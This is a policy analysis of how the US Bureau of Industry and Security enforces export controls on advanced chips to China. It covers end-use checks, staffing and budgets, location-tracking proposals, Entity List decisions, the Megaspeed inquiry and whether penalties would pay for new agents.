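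Estevez and McCaul disagreed mainly over which goods to deny China. McCaul wanted to deny a broad range, while Estevez had defended letting China build a commercial airliner with American technology. The more trade the United States allows, the more it still depends on checks and paperwork to keep that trade civilian. It faces the same problem if it licenses sales of chips it would otherwise deny, on condition that only civilian customers use them.

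Estevez's argument is persuasive for the most advanced chips. The presence of a banned chip in a Chinese data centre is already evidence of a violation, so BIS does not need to visit to find out whether the chip serves a military purpose. But a ban makes smuggling more profitable, and BIS has to find out how the chips got to China. Much of that work is in other countries, where its inspectors have more freedom.

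### Where checks have more to offer

Most checks already take place outside China. BIS reported 1,500 worldwide in 2023, so the 130 or so in China made up about 9 percent. Kurland said the overwhelming majority targeted either Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries or exports bound for China, directly or indirectly.

In those countries a check can establish where the goods are, and it can also give BIS grounds to put a company on the Entity List, even when the company tries to obstruct the check. In September 2025 BIS listed AR Sales, an Indian company, for diverting or trying to divert American goods to Russia. BIS also cited evasive or misleading behaviour that had prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

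Checks may also deter companies that are never checked. A distributor in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur, for example, might turn down a suspicious order because an inspector could ask about it later. This effect is plausible, especially where BIS can return for up to five years, but no official has offered evidence of its size. Deterrence should be weakest in China, where companies know roughly how long they will have to prepare.

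The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced in the US House that July, would have the Commerce Department run a five-year programme with at least 20 export control officers at American embassies and consulates, covering every region of the world. Besides doing checks, the officers would identify the best targets and work with local governments.

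Twenty officers would have been a large increase when Kamlager-Dove wrote the bill, which put the existing number at 11. Kessler reported 25 a year later, so a minimum of 20 would now mainly protect the posts from later cuts. The requirement to cover every region would matter more, because BIS would no longer rely on flying agents to places such as South America. But it would do little for inspections in China, because a US law cannot lift the limits in the 2004 agreement.

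Resident officers also mean fewer trips for agents based in the United States, who are busy. Kessler's testimony did not compare their caseloads with those at other agencies, but BIS did in its 2026 budget submission. The average BIS field agent was handling 23 cases, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. (Another page of the submission gives 26 cases and 19 leads.) BIS did not explain whether the agencies count cases in the same way, but differences in counting alone are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

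### How much more checking would catch: an illustration

Simple arithmetic helps separate the effect of staffing from the effect of access. The numbers are invented, except for the 1,500 checks. Suppose 150,000 foreign companies receive American goods that BIS cares about, and BIS picks companies to check at random. With 1,500 checks a year, the fraction it checks, p, is 1 percent. With ten times as many checks, p is 10 percent.

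Suppose a smuggling network buys through k front companies. Each escapes a check with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k, and BIS checks at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Front companies (k) | 1,500 checks (p = 1%) | 15,000 checks (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

On these assumptions, a tenfold increase in checks would raise the chance that a network with ten fronts is visited in a given year from one in ten to about two in three.

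But a visit may not expose a diverting company, because the officer may arrive after it has borrowed servers for the day or before it has resold the real ones. If a check exposes a diverting company with probability d, the chance of exposing at least one front falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^k. Suppose that months of warning reduce d to 10 percent. Then 15,000 checks give BIS a 10 percent chance of exposing a network with ten fronts, the same as 1,500 checks that always expose a diverting company. More staff can raise p, but the Chinese government can hold it down by refusing visits, and it also has a large influence on d.

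Even a successful check may expose only one front. The other nine can carry on unless BIS can connect them to it.

BIS chooses its targets rather than checking companies at random, and good targeting improves the odds far more cheaply than extra visits do. Suppose its analysts pick out 3,000 suspicious companies and BIS uses all 1,500 checks on them, so that each company has a 50 percent chance of a visit. If five of the network's ten fronts are on the list, BIS has a 97 percent chance of checking at least one, without any additional inspectors. If the analysts have missed all ten, the chance is zero. The value of each inspector therefore depends heavily on the list of targets.

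### Tracking the chips instead

Another approach is to verify the chips' locations remotely. The Chip Security Act, proposed by a bipartisan group of lawmakers in 2025, would require export-controlled advanced chips to ship with a way of verifying their location, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*. Chipmakers would report to BIS periodically, and BIS would study more advanced ways of preventing diversion to China. Researchers have proposed verifying location by timing a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby.

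This would avoid the main weakness of inspections in China, because it could cover every new chip all year without the ministry's consent. It also fits well with Estevez's threshold. If no chip above a certain level may go to China, BIS mostly needs to know where the chips are, which the technology measures. It would not reveal who was renting a chip's computing power from abroad, or help with chips already sold without the feature or with most other controlled goods.

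Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025, thought the idea "a little bit misplaced" for the time being. He doubted that companies were ready to build it into their chips, and he expected many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate. He preferred more money for BIS, stronger end-use monitoring and better customer checks by the industry, with investigators reconstructing a chip's route from paperwork and visits. BIS officials also doubted in 2024 that tracking would solve the problem. Researchers have warned that some related features, such as chips that automatically block forbidden uses, could take years to build.

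Dunlap's point about false alarms is serious, though he had recently joined Akin, a law firm that advises exporters, and chipmakers would bear much of the cost of a tracking requirement. If a million chips reported their location and 0.1 percent gave a wrong reading in a year, BIS would have 1,000 false leads, two-thirds as many as the end-use checks it did in 2023. Staff could dismiss many of them without a site visit, for instance by asking the owner for a second reading, and a cluster of chips that went silent together would deserve more attention than a single odd result. Location verification could therefore make up for some of the access BIS lacks in China, but BIS would need analysts to sort the alerts and inspectors to follow up the important ones.

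## The case that money is not the main constraint

Congress funds BIS's agents, but their superiors assign their work and decide which companies go on the Entity List and how quickly cases proceed. Critics of both administrations have argued that better decisions would improve enforcement more than a larger budget would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority thought BIS approved too many licences for China under President Biden. The complaint about BIS under President Trump is easier to test because Export Enforcement's budget has grown since 2024.

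### Decisions that need few staff

The best evidence for this view is the Entity List. Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter of 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that BIS had added no entries to the list since 9 October 2025. It had added 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023. A shortage of researchers could explain a slower pace but does not easily explain a complete stop in a year when the enforcement budget rose. Warren also cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies it had already deemed security risks. If that is right, most of the research on those companies was done and only the decision to list them remained.

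BIS also issued a rule in September 2025 that extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. In November it suspended the rule for a year, and having more analysts would not have reversed that decision.

Political direction can also tighten controls without extra money, since refusing a licence application takes no more staff than approving one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 such licences. The first figure covers four years and the second only nine months, but the annual rate still fell by well over 90 percent.

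Licensing delays are harder to blame on the current leadership. Warren contrasted an average of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023, but BIS put the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown came before Trump returned to office. A 43-day government shutdown also delayed reviews in late 2025. However, BIS processed only about 30,500 applications that year, a fifth fewer than its 2019–2023 average, and still did not get faster.

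Staff losses and management may both have contributed to the delays. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* attributed them to staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at BIS and to tighter reviews. Warren cited reports that Kessler was stalling applications while he reviewed large numbers of related documents. If so, hiring more licensing officers would get applications to him sooner but would not speed up his review.

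### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and former Nvidia customer. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

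The account of what happened next comes mainly from a *New York Times* report of 9 November 2026, much of it based on unnamed officials. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. An unnamed Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book.

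Company lawyers sometimes talk to agents about cases involving their firms. But the agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and took over the case in late 2025.

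This could mean that Nvidia's approach derailed a promising investigation, or that Justice took the case to protect it. The unnamed sources themselves gave the second explanation, and in neither account did Kessler tell the agents to drop anything. The two departments said in their joint statement only that Justice took the lead after the June check, without mentioning the email or the pause.

The Justice Department is still running a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), published by Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows allegations about public officials and companies. The tracker also reports that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance".

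Commerce had also not put Megaspeed on the Entity List as of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". The government needs only a reasonable belief to list a company, far less than prosecutors need for a conviction. Commerce could hardly have been waiting to keep the inquiry secret, since agents had interviewed the chief executive in June 2025.

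Later reports alleged problems beyond the Megaspeed case. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cited former Commerce officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. In early December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quoted an unnamed source who said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI.

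In response to the *Times* report, a Commerce spokesperson said the department was "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure. In the joint statement, Commerce and Justice added that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. That is good evidence that many cases do reach prosecution. It does not disprove the allegation that others stalled, because the count excludes cases that officials quietly drop.

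Congress has begun its own inquiries. House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on 19 November to ask what influence Nvidia had over the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The Republican chairs of three House committees had asked Nvidia's chief executive to a closed briefing. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. Public Trust Tracker's 1 December list of bodies reviewing the matter did not include the Commerce Department's inspector general.

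A lack of agents does not seem to have stopped Commerce's work on Megaspeed, whatever the reason for the transfer. BIS had kept investigators on the case since 2024 and had sent a team to Singapore.

### What GAO found about planning

GAO's June 2025 review supports this argument more firmly than anonymous accounts can. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, requested the review, and GAO conducted it from February 2024 to June 2025, so it mostly covers the bureau under the Biden administration.

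BIS last made a staffing plan in 2016. It analyzed what its staff did, how often they did it and how long it took, and recommended how the bureau should grow from fiscal 2018 to 2022. BIS never mentioned the plan in its budget requests for those years. Officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

BIS now estimates its needs one year at a time. Its officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from looking further ahead, which is understandable after three years of flat funding. But BIS gave GAO no documents showing how it decided how many positions to request each year. It had hired a contractor to estimate the workload of its new supply-chain office but had done nothing comparable for licensing or enforcement. The workload figures it provided cover the number of checks and applications but not the hours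 each one takes, so nobody can calculate from them how many staff BIS needs.

The rest of GAO's study was about licensing. Officials at the departments of Defense, Energy and State said they could not easily see everything BIS knew about a foreign buyer. BIS writes reports on how risky particular buyers are and stores them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department reviewers sometimes did not know that a report existed. Reviewers had recommended denying an application just to trigger the formal dispute process, in which BIS has to share more information. The process takes up time at every agency involved.

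BIS had also removed conditions from licences without consulting the departments that proposed them. Defense officials identified seven such licences and said they had found the changes while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS said it removed conditions from five of them because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the deal. It said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two.

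GAO made four recommendations, and Commerce accepted all of them:

- Develop a long-term workforce plan.
- Give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application.
- Consult them before changing licence conditions.
- Agree written guidance with them on how to use conditions.

Sharing information fully may require new computer systems, but the other three mostly require managers' time. GAO criticized BIS for being unable to determine how many people it needed, and warned that BIS might struggle to do its job without the right staff. It did not conclude that BIS had enough people. When Kessler asked Congress for more enforcement staff a year later, his prepared testimony did not mention a workforce plan.

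### Where staff time goes

BIS has lost experienced people as well as posts. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Gibson Dunn lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote that senior career officials had left or been encouraged to leave, taking their expertise with them. A new appropriation can quickly fund replacements, but they would need longer to gain the same knowledge.

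Tariffs also take up staff time. BIS has opened more than a dozen investigations into whether imports such as steel, cars and semiconductors threaten national security, which it says is more than under any previous administration. The group that runs them is in Export Administration, the same arm as the licensing engineers, so tariff work probably takes more staff time from licensing and technical support for prosecutions than from the agents' investigations. BIS has not published how many hours the tariff work takes.

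How much a larger budget helps stop chip smuggling will also depend on how many of the new agents work on it. BIS's annual report lists 63 of the 65 criminal convictions that came from its investigations in fiscal 2025. By a count of those entries, 28 involved firearms, ammunition or gun parts, many of them bound for Mexico or the Caribbean, and only two involved semiconductor technology for China. The list does not show that managers neglected chips, because BIS regulates many firearms exports and these cases began years ago.

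Meanwhile, exporters are getting less guidance. Powers (2026), in the CSIS analysis *Mind the Gap*, found that Commerce was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also found that government-led training and outreach had slowed as fines rose. Less guidance can create work for agents, because companies screen far more customers than BIS could, and one that misunderstands a rule may sell to a front company in good faith.

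BIS still helps exporters, though. It answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 15 percent more than the year before. The increase may reflect better service, or exporters may have had more questions because BIS was explaining less elsewhere.

### Whether fines would pay for new agents

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the agents he wanted would bring in "way, way more revenue" than they cost, Roll Call reported. The administration's main evidence is that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 figure consists of $108 million in civil penalties, which BIS imposes, and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which courts order.

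Two cases account for three-quarters of the $324 million. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, received a civil penalty of $95 million and a criminal fine of $78 million for supplying a Chinese military university. BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid its criminal fine. The second case, a fraud case over helicopters in the Philippines, led to a $70 million forfeiture. The charges included aircraft fraud and employing unlicensed mechanics, but none was for an export violation.

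The choice of 2024 as a baseline matters a lot. BIS imposed its largest penalty ever in April 2023, when it fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for dealing with Huawei, according to Fenwick's *BIS Report Highlights Increased U.S. Export Controls Enforcement*. The 2025 total is only 8 percent above that single fine.

| Year | Civil penalties | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least $300m | Seagate, $300m |
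| 2024 | $10m | none above $10m |
| 2025 | $108m | Cadence, $95m |
| 2026, to mid-July | at least $252m | Applied Materials, $252m |

In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice called the rise in penalties "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". That is true only when 2025 is compared with 2024. Seagate's fine and the 2024 penalties alone average $79 million a year over Biden's term, so penalties in 2025 were at most about four times the Biden average.

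The number of civil penalties did not rise with their value. BIS's annual report lists ten under its main export rules in fiscal 2025. BIS imposed five between 1 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the other five between 27 June and the end of September. New leadership often slows settlements for a few months, and ten cases are too few to establish a trend. Other measures improved. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023, without an increase in its overall budget.

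Lutnick's claim is plausible on average. From 2024 to mid-July 2026, BIS imposed at least $370 million in civil penalties, while Export Enforcement's budgets for fiscal 2024 to 2026 totaled roughly $294 million. The penalties go to the Treasury, not BIS, so Congress would still have to appropriate the agents' salaries, but the government as a whole could take in more than it spends.

It is much less clear that additional agents would bring in enough new fines to cover their cost. To cover the $152 million for the new agents and support specialists, BIS would need another case the size of Applied Materials every 20 months, on top of those its existing staff would find. Such cases are rare and slow. Kharon, which sells sanctions compliance data, described the large penalties of early 2026 as the result of long-term investigations. Apart from Cadence's, civil penalties in fiscal 2025 averaged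 $1.4 million, and BIS would need more than 100 extra settlements of that size each year to cover the same cost.

The law also limits the fines an agent's cases can bring in. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported that David Peters, who heads BIS enforcement, thought the maximum fines were too low to deter violations. The limit is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Congress could raise it without adding staff at BIS.

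Fines are a poor measure of how much diversion BIS prevents. They punish exports that have already happened, and an agency that stopped every illegal shipment would collect nothing. They also come mostly from established companies that can pay, whereas a smuggler's front company can close. One man convicted in fiscal 2025 of sending firearms and ammunition to North Korea received eight years in prison and no fine. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after BIS asked for its records. If the request prompted that decision, it may have kept more chips out of China than a large fine would have, without raising any money. Agents under pressure to cover their own cost with fines would have good reason to pursue American manufacturers instead of smugglers.

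### Why both problems can exist at once

Supporters of a larger BIS can accept most of this criticism and still want more agents. Poor management can cause a staff shortage. In the summer of 2025, unnamed sources quoted by Marine Link said the bureau was nearly paralysed. They said it had failed to issue expected rules, pushed out experts, and lost staff through buyouts and resignations.

How much new staff would help depends on where cases get stuck. If agents complete 100 investigations a year and their superiors act on 40 percent of them, doubling the number of agents would raise the number of actions from 40 to 80. But if the superiors will act on only 40 cases a year, the extra agents would only lengthen the queue. The halt in Entity List additions looks like the second situation. Criminal cases look more like the first, since prosecutors outside Commerce decide whether to bring charges,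 and indictments have risen.

Staff also outlast their leaders. A president can replace the head of BIS much faster than the bureau can recruit and train several hundred people, and many agents hired with 2027 funding would still be there under the next administration. The current leadership's failings are therefore a weak reason to keep the bureau small, though they may limit what the money achieves in the first few years.
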